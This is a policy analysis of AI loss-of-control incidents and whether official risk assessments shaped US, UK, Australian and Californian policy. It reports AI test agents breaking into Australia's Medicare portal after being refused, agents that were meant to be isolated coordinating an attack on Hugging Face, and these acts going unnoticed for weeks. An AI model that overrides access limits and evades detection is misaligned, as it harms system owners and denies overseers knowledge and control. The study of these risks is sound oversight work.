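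Detection also depends on what the tests measure. A test that scores only the answer gives full marks to an agent that breaks into a website to find it. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that testers should also examine the methods agents use.

A shared definition might have changed how officials treated the case. Services Australia treated it as a cyber incident, and by that standard the "low" rating was reasonable, since little of value had leaked and the portal was old and separate from Medicare's main systems. A briefing for the minister on 18 September said that the breach had no regulatory implications. Nobody had yet contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute, which heard of the breach only after one of the minister's staff asked by text message whether Services Australia had been in touch with it. The incident mattered mainly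 because an AI had carried it out, which gave officials a reason to rethink the country's AI policy that the same breach by a person would not have.

RAND's definition might not have solved this. RAND called for criteria to identify a loss of control, but limited the term to "potentially catastrophic" failures. An official who applied that test to a statistics portal might well have filed the email under routine flaws. The threshold for reporting an incident has to be much lower than the threshold for declaring an emergency. Australia's review of the incident proposed a reporting duty closer to this standard, covering "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" whether or not they could lead to catastrophe.

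The breach did not test RAND's advice on containment, because the agent had finished long before anyone noticed and OpenAI found no sign of continuing access. Ordinary security might have been enough to stop it. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government soon ordered its departments to review their outdated systems.

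### Are these early cases of loss of control?

The agents in both incidents did things nobody had authorized, but people could still switch them off, change their training and repair the damage without extreme cost. The Medicare breach looks like a deviation on the scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Corrective measures stop working at the top level of the five-level scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, but they still worked here.

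A sceptic can go further and deny that the incidents are evidence of loss-of-control risk. The agents were trying to do well on the tasks they had been given. They did not resist shutdown, and there is no public evidence that they tried to gain lasting power. The Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On this view, the company ran a powerful tool carelessly, and the remedy is to restore the safeguards.

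A sceptic could also cite OpenAI's review, which covered "billions" of test and training runs, while the company has notified a little over 100 organizations worldwide of incidents. If there were only one billion runs, and one incident run for each of 100 organizations, the rate would be one in ten million.

But the same figures can also be alarming. At a rate of one in ten million, a billion runs would still produce a hundred break-ins, and developers are running more agents every year. The count was also incomplete because OpenAI was still reviewing its records. And in theory, loss of control can happen even if an AI system doesn't want power for its own sake. In the Gladstone report's version, a system evades people because they are in the way of its task. The Medicare agent did this on a small scale when the portal rejected its request.

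It is even more troubling that nobody noticed for nearly eight weeks, because people can switch off a system only if they know it is doing something wrong. If the agent had copied itself elsewhere in June, OpenAI might not have learned about it until August. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated coordinated with each other, so a developer cannot safely assume that each failure will stay small and separate.

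These incidents are strong evidence that current agents sometimes override clear limits without being told to, and that developers can fail to notice. Because no agent had to keep control away from people trying to regain it, the incidents are weak evidence that a model could do so. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If that is right, the early stages would look like these small incidents, but such incidents would also occur if developers went on to fix the problem and nothing worse followed.

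The earlier assessments were partly right. RAND Europe was right that detecting problems depended on developers and that thresholds for escalation were missing. The House of Lords Library summarized the view before 2026 as agreement among experts that AI systems could not undermine human control. That view still holds if control means being able to stop a system eventually, but it looks much weaker if control includes knowing what the system is doing.

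### What the official inquiries have found

Australia announced the breach on 24 September 2026 and began a rapid review the same day. Under its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet was to examine whether Australia's laws, lines of responsibility and information-sharing arrangements were fit for an AI-related cyber incident. Because the review focused on the government's readiness, it was unlikely to explain why the agent behaved as it did.

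The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November but withheld the findings behind them, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. However, the text only recommends that the government "consider" such reporting, the same verb Somani and colleagues had used 16 months earlier. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the text creates no duty and sets no start date.

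At a hearing of Parliament's joint select committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologized and admitted that OpenAI should have informed Australia much sooner. He accepted that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI was reviewing tests back to November 2025, which the company said cost more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian case. Both companies acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary and said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

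Marles said in September that the breach raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. By November the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a story compiled from other outlets' reports.

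Axios reported in September that US Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the agency's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

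Most of what the public knows about the Medicare breach still comes from OpenAI. Services Australia checked its logs to see whether the agent had done anything the company left out of its account, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation. The logs can show what the agent did to the portal, but OpenAI has the records of the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and how many other agents behaved the same way.

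## What the assessments changed in policy

Australia's government accepted its reviewers' recommendations less than seven weeks after announcing the Medicare breach. Most of the earlier assessments, written before anything had gone wrong, got no public response that quickly. They may still have changed policy, because a minister can act on a report without replying to it. But governments often have other reasons for adopting policies that resemble a report's advice.

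### Four tests of influence

If a report changed a policy, the policy should have come after the report and should match what it proposed, preferably in a detail that few others had suggested. Officials should have cited the report when they drafted or defended the policy, and no other cause, such as an election or an accident, should explain the policy equally well.

The order of events is the only evidence that can settle by itself whether a report changed a policy, since nobody can act on a report that doesn't exist yet. But authors often brief officials while they are still writing, so the people behind a report may have influenced a policy that came before it.

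Matches between an assessment's recommendations and government policy are easy to find, but they are weak evidence that the assessment influenced the policy. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) noted that many of the 89 recommendations in a congressional report agreed with President Trump's AI Action Plan, for example on giving researchers more computing power. Even if the plan's writers had never read the report, and each recommendation had only an independent 5 percent chance of appearing in the plan, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.95^89, or about 99 percent.

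Citations can overstate or understate a report's influence on policy. An official may cite a report to support a decision she had already made, or avoid citing one by controversial authors even though it changed her mind.

These tests depend on public records. A briefing that persuades one official to put AI on a meeting's agenda may matter a great deal and leave no public record. An assessment could therefore have influenced a policy that fails the tests, but nobody has good grounds for saying that it did.

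### Biden's order and memorandum

President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 October 2023. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, to tell the government about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. The dangers listed in the order included a model evading "human control or oversight" through deception, so active loss of control was part of US policy before most of the assessments existed.

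Gladstone AI also wanted the government to track training compute, but its documents could not have influenced the order. Its earlier survey is dated November 2023, and it delivered its action plan almost four months after the order. The authors may still have influenced the order directly, since they had been briefing officials since 2021.

A simpler explanation is that the order made compulsory part of what leading companies had already promised the Biden White House. Those voluntary promises covered testing their models and sharing details of them, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The order's text refers to none of the assessments. Its influence on them is clearer, since it led to the DHS study of AI and weapons of mass destruction.

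In September 2024, after Gladstone's action plan came out, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the reporting duty into practice. Companies above the same 10^26 threshold would have reported every quarter. The rule included neither the licences nor the ceiling on training that the plan had recommended, which suggests that the plan had not changed many minds in the administration. Biden left office before the department finished the rule.

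In October 2024 Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI*. It made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing and asked it to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and malicious behaviour by autonomous models. Officials would probably have written much the same memorandum without the DHS study, because the 2023 order had already required a memorandum, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August to testing by the institute. The study may still have strengthened the case for testing, since it had recommended four months before the memorandum that developers let outsiders test their models.

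A framework published with the memorandum forbade agencies to use AI in ways that remove people from decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's researchers raised concerns about this kind of automation in their assessment for DHS, but published it a few days too late to have caused the ban. The National Security Commission on AI is more likely to have influenced the ban, since in 2021 it urged the government to affirm publicly that only people can authorize a nuclear strike. That was already government policy, though, and the Pentagon stated it publicly in 2022. The memorandum mentions neither Gladstone nor the interim International AI Safety Report.

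### After the change of administration

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out nine days later. The repeal fulfilled a promise in the 2024 Republican platform, and none of the assessments had recommended it. The revocation left the memorandum in place.

Three days after the repeal, Trump asked for a new plan. The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, focuses mostly on building AI faster and staying ahead of China. It also calls for testing frontier models for national security risks, researching how to control AI systems, preparing for AI incidents, and screening people who order synthetic DNA, with the government doing the model testing. The screening proposal resembles the DHS study's proposal that suppliers of risky tools check their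 customers, but biologists had asked for such screening for years, and Biden's order had also provided for it. The plan encourages developers to publish model weights, which is the opposite of what Gladstone wanted.

The plan does not credit any of the assessments. It followed more than 10,000 public comments, so even a close match between the plan and an assessment would be hard to trace to one report.

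In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used regulations "under the guise of national security", and told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. No assessment had proposed these changes. The administration later renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with Trump's preferred term for AI.

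By November 2026 the US centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the administration may soften findings to please the industry, while others hope closeness to the president will bring the centre more money. Several assessments had recommended more independent testing of models. The United States still nominally has a body that does this, but outsiders can no longer see its results.

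Congress was more receptive to worries about very advanced systems. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee has to plan for systems more capable than any that exist, including AGI. Its tasks include forecasting the technology, tracking what rivals do with it and working out how people would keep control of it. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

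The first two of these would fit in the National Security Commission's 2021 report, while the interest in AGI is closer to Gladstone's. The act cites neither report. Mark Beall, the Gladstone co-author who had turned to lobbying, testified to a House committee about advanced AI in June 2025, six months before the act passed, but legislators were hearing similar warnings from other people.

### The White House accord

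Trump signed another order on AI in June 2026. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarizes the order's aims as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation, protecting computer systems from "external threats" and stopping adversaries from stealing American technology. At least in EY's summary, the danger the order addresses comes from hostile people.

Four months later, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each company would have an internal team and an independent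 outside auditor or evaluator check these controls, and a board committee oversee both.

The accord treats the model itself as something that might misbehave. The main change since June was the news of that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. RAND Europe's advice on loss-of-control emergencies had been available for more than a year by then and had not led to anything similar. This is good evidence that the incidents, rather than the assessments, pushed the White House to act.

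The assessments might still have supplied the content. The DHS study covered outside testing, and California's panel had wanted more openness from developers. But the passages in The Western Journal cite no earlier report, and the combination of internal controls, auditors and a board committee looks more like the rules for publicly traded companies. Jay Clayton, whom Trump soon chose to lead his AI policy, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates such companies.

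Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. The text says "it may make sense to codify" the measures in law later. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

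Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement creates no common auditor and no standard testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and how. It can also end the arrangement, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but they work under legal standards, and regulators can punish them for violations.

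At first the White House did not explain how it would check that the companies kept their promises. On 3 December it announced a timetable, which Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the timetable does not require anyone to publish what the auditor finds.

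### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, a few days after meeting the companies' leaders (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its three vice chairs come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

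Most of what the public knows about the task force's charter comes from the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which summarizes the Journal's story, says the members will review the risks from AI and how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, then recommend improvements that existing law allows. Industry remains primarily responsible for managing the risks. Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* adds that the members will consider what responsibility the federal government should have.

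The 120-day reporting period began when the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The report is therefore due on 12 February 2027, though the charter allows an extension. As of early December, no interim findings on risk appear to have become public, though officials had met the companies to agree on the dates for the accord.

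At its first meeting, the task force commissioned another assessment, this time from the president's science advisers. Gold lists its three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The DHS studies had already covered the first two. The third is new for this administration and is closer to loss of control than anything in the intelligence agencies' annual assessment that March.

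The task force also wants companies to report incidents to the government sooner. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its leaders' warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification." It also reports that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, the vice chair from the Pentagon, is to build the reporting system.

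Of the assessments, RAND Europe's study, which asked governments to consider mandatory incident reporting, most resembles the task force's work. The study came first and its content partly matches, but none of the published accounts mentions it. OpenAI's slowness to recognize and report its agents' break-ins could also easily explain why officials wanted to be notified, even without the study.

It is unclear whether reporting will become mandatory. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that proposes examining a legal requirement to notify the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get round safeguards. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports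 without a new law. Clayton's group could recommend the same, since it was told to work within existing authorities, though this would mean asking Trump to restore part of an order he had repealed.

The Justice Department has also formed a task force to work with Clayton's. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes its targets as foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. Misuse by these groups is weaponization, which prosecutors know how to deal with, although one of the task force's leaders also wants to press companies to keep safeguards over how their systems behave.

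Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work but that safety and public trust also require the government. Clayton gives more weight to speed, telling the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

### Britain: an institute without a law

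The UK government published its 2023 papers on 25 October, and the next day Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced AISI in a speech that also presented their findings. The papers had called for more research into the risks, which the institute was going to do. At first glance, this makes the founding of AISI look like a clear success for the papers.

AISI began as a taskforce on frontier models, which ministers announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. The taskforce spent that summer hiring researchers. Officials may well have seen drafts of the papers while they planned the next step, but the government decided to spend the money before GO-Science had finished consulting its experts. The papers and the institute most likely both came from the same concern within the government.

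Two other British measures came too early to have resulted from the assessments. The Central AI Risk Function originated in the government's promise of central monitoring in a March 2023 white paper. The National Risk Register, the public version of the government's list of possible emergencies, included AI in August 2023. Its examples were disinformation and lost economic competitiveness, not a system that evades control.

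The register put AI among the "chronic" risks, meaning long-term problems that gradually weaken a country. For an acute risk such as a pandemic, officials describe a reasonable worst case, score its likelihood and impact, and plan for it. They don't do this for chronic risks, which the government moved to a separate publication in 2025. The chronic classification suits passive loss of control quite well, but is much less suited to a sudden event, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. RAND Europe's advice on emergencies had no obvious place in it.

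In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. None of the assessments had asked for this either. The institute still worked on loss of control after the change, and published its tests of self-replication later that year.

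The AI bill is the most instructive British case because it suggests that assessments alone do not produce legislation, even in the country where they seemed most likely to. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the intention more vaguely. Ministers then put the bill off several times, reportedly because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and because the bill had become caught up in a dispute over copyright. More than two years later, Parliament had still not passed such a law, even though the government had a large majority in the House of Commons. By then the government had paid for two full editions of the International AI Safety Report, and its own institute had published worrying test results.

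### California: a report and a law that match

Governor Gavin Newsom received his expert panel's final report in June 2025 and signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September. The law applies to developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employee whistleblowers.

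The panel's report had the clearest effect on policy of any of the assessments. The law matches its main proposals, which were more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The law's opening findings name the panel, and Newsom said that the law built on the report.

Much of the law, though, uses ideas that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, had before the panel's report. He had also written SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which already contained safety plans, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a threshold of 10^26. Wiener put the whistleblower protection into his new bill in February 2025, several weeks before the panel published even a draft.

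In July 2025, about three weeks after the panel's final report, Wiener added transparency and reporting duties to his second bill and announced that he was following the panel's recommendations. He left out the most contested parts of the first bill, SB 1047, such as the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom had asked for expert advice when he vetoed the first bill, and signing the second let him say he had taken it. The report therefore probably affected the law's form and made it easier for Newsom to sign.

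The July amendments to Wiener's bill closely followed the panel's themes. Two other events helped the bill but don't explain that similarity: the US Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Anthropic supported the bill in September. Newsom might have signed a milder bill even without the panel.

The law also falls short of the panel's advice in places. Companies must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they are not required to use any. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident by itself only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably have met neither condition.

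California has nevertheless acted on less harmful incidents. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*).

### The results side by side

The table compares each policy with the assessment most likely to have influenced it. "None known" in the citation column means that neither the policy nor public accounts of it mention any assessment.

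| Policy | Closest assessment | Came after it? | Matches it? | Cited? | Best rival explanation | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Gladstone | No | Partly | None known | Companies' earlier promises | None |
| US national security memorandum, October 2024 | DHS weapons study | Yes | Partly | None known | The 2023 order required it | Weak |
| Repeal of the order, January 2025 | None | – | – | None known | Election promise | None |
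| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | DHS weapons study | Yes | Partly | None known | Older campaigns for DNA screening | Weak |
| New names for the UK and US institutes, 2025 | None | – | – | None known | New governments | None |
| Pentagon committee on advanced AI | National Security Commission, Gladstone | Yes | Partly | None known | Rivalry with China, lobbying | Weak |
| White House accord, September 2026 | DHS weapons study | Yes | Partly | None known | Break-ins of summer 2026 | Weak |
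| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | RAND Europe | Yes | Partly | None known | Break-ins of summer 2026 | Weak |
| Founding of AISI | UK papers of 2023 | By a day | Yes | Yes | Taskforce set up in April 2023 | Weak |
| UK risk function and risk register, 2023 | UK papers of 2023 | No | Partly | None known | Earlier government plans | None |
| UK AI bill | International AI Safety Report | No law yet | – | – | – | None |
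| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | California's panel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wiener's earlier bill | Fairly strong |

### Why most of the advice went nowhere

Elections interrupted several of the assessments before anyone could act on them. Gladstone expected the licensing agency it proposed to take at least four years to set up, so an administration that began the work in 2024 would have had to leave it to the winner of that November's election. RAND published its comparison of catastrophes within days of the same election. A president can also revoke a predecessor's orders, as Trump did. A later president could undo his own task force in the same way. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, according to Hindustan Times.

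Elections can't be the whole explanation, since Labour has governed Britain since July 2024 without producing its bill. Another difficulty is that governments often disowned the reports, as the State Department did with Gladstone's plan and DSIT with its own papers. This lets authors write things that ministers would not approve, but it also means no minister has to defend the conclusions or explain ignoring them.

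No one was required to reply to the assessments either. In some other fields, a reply is expected. The US Transportation Secretary must respond in writing within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and must give reasons for any refusal. British ministers normally answer a select committee's report within two months. Gladstone's plan had no such deadline, and Congress set no date for the emergency planning it required in its 2022 Act. The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, so a government can welcome it without changing any policy. Clayton's task force will send its report to Trump and his chief of staff. Published accounts of its charter do not mention any duty to publish the report or answer it.

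Requiring governments to respond to the assessments they commission would add little work. Governments could still reject bad advice, and under such a rule the public would have learned whether the State Department rejected Gladstone's proposals on their merits or lost interest in them.

Some proposals also asked for more than legislators would accept. Gregory Allen predicted in 2024 that Gladstone's proposed ceiling on training had almost no chance without an outside shock. That shock came in the summer of 2026, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. More modest proposals did not do much better. DHS's guidance was not binding, and RAND Europe asked governments to "consider" mandatory reporting, which they can do without ever requiring it.

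California's panel was also moderate. It had an advantage because a governor had asked for advice on a particular decision, and a legislator already had a bill before the state senate to which he could add the panel's advice. By contrast, the State Department bureau that sponsored Gladstone's report could not have licensed an AI company even if it had agreed with the whole report.
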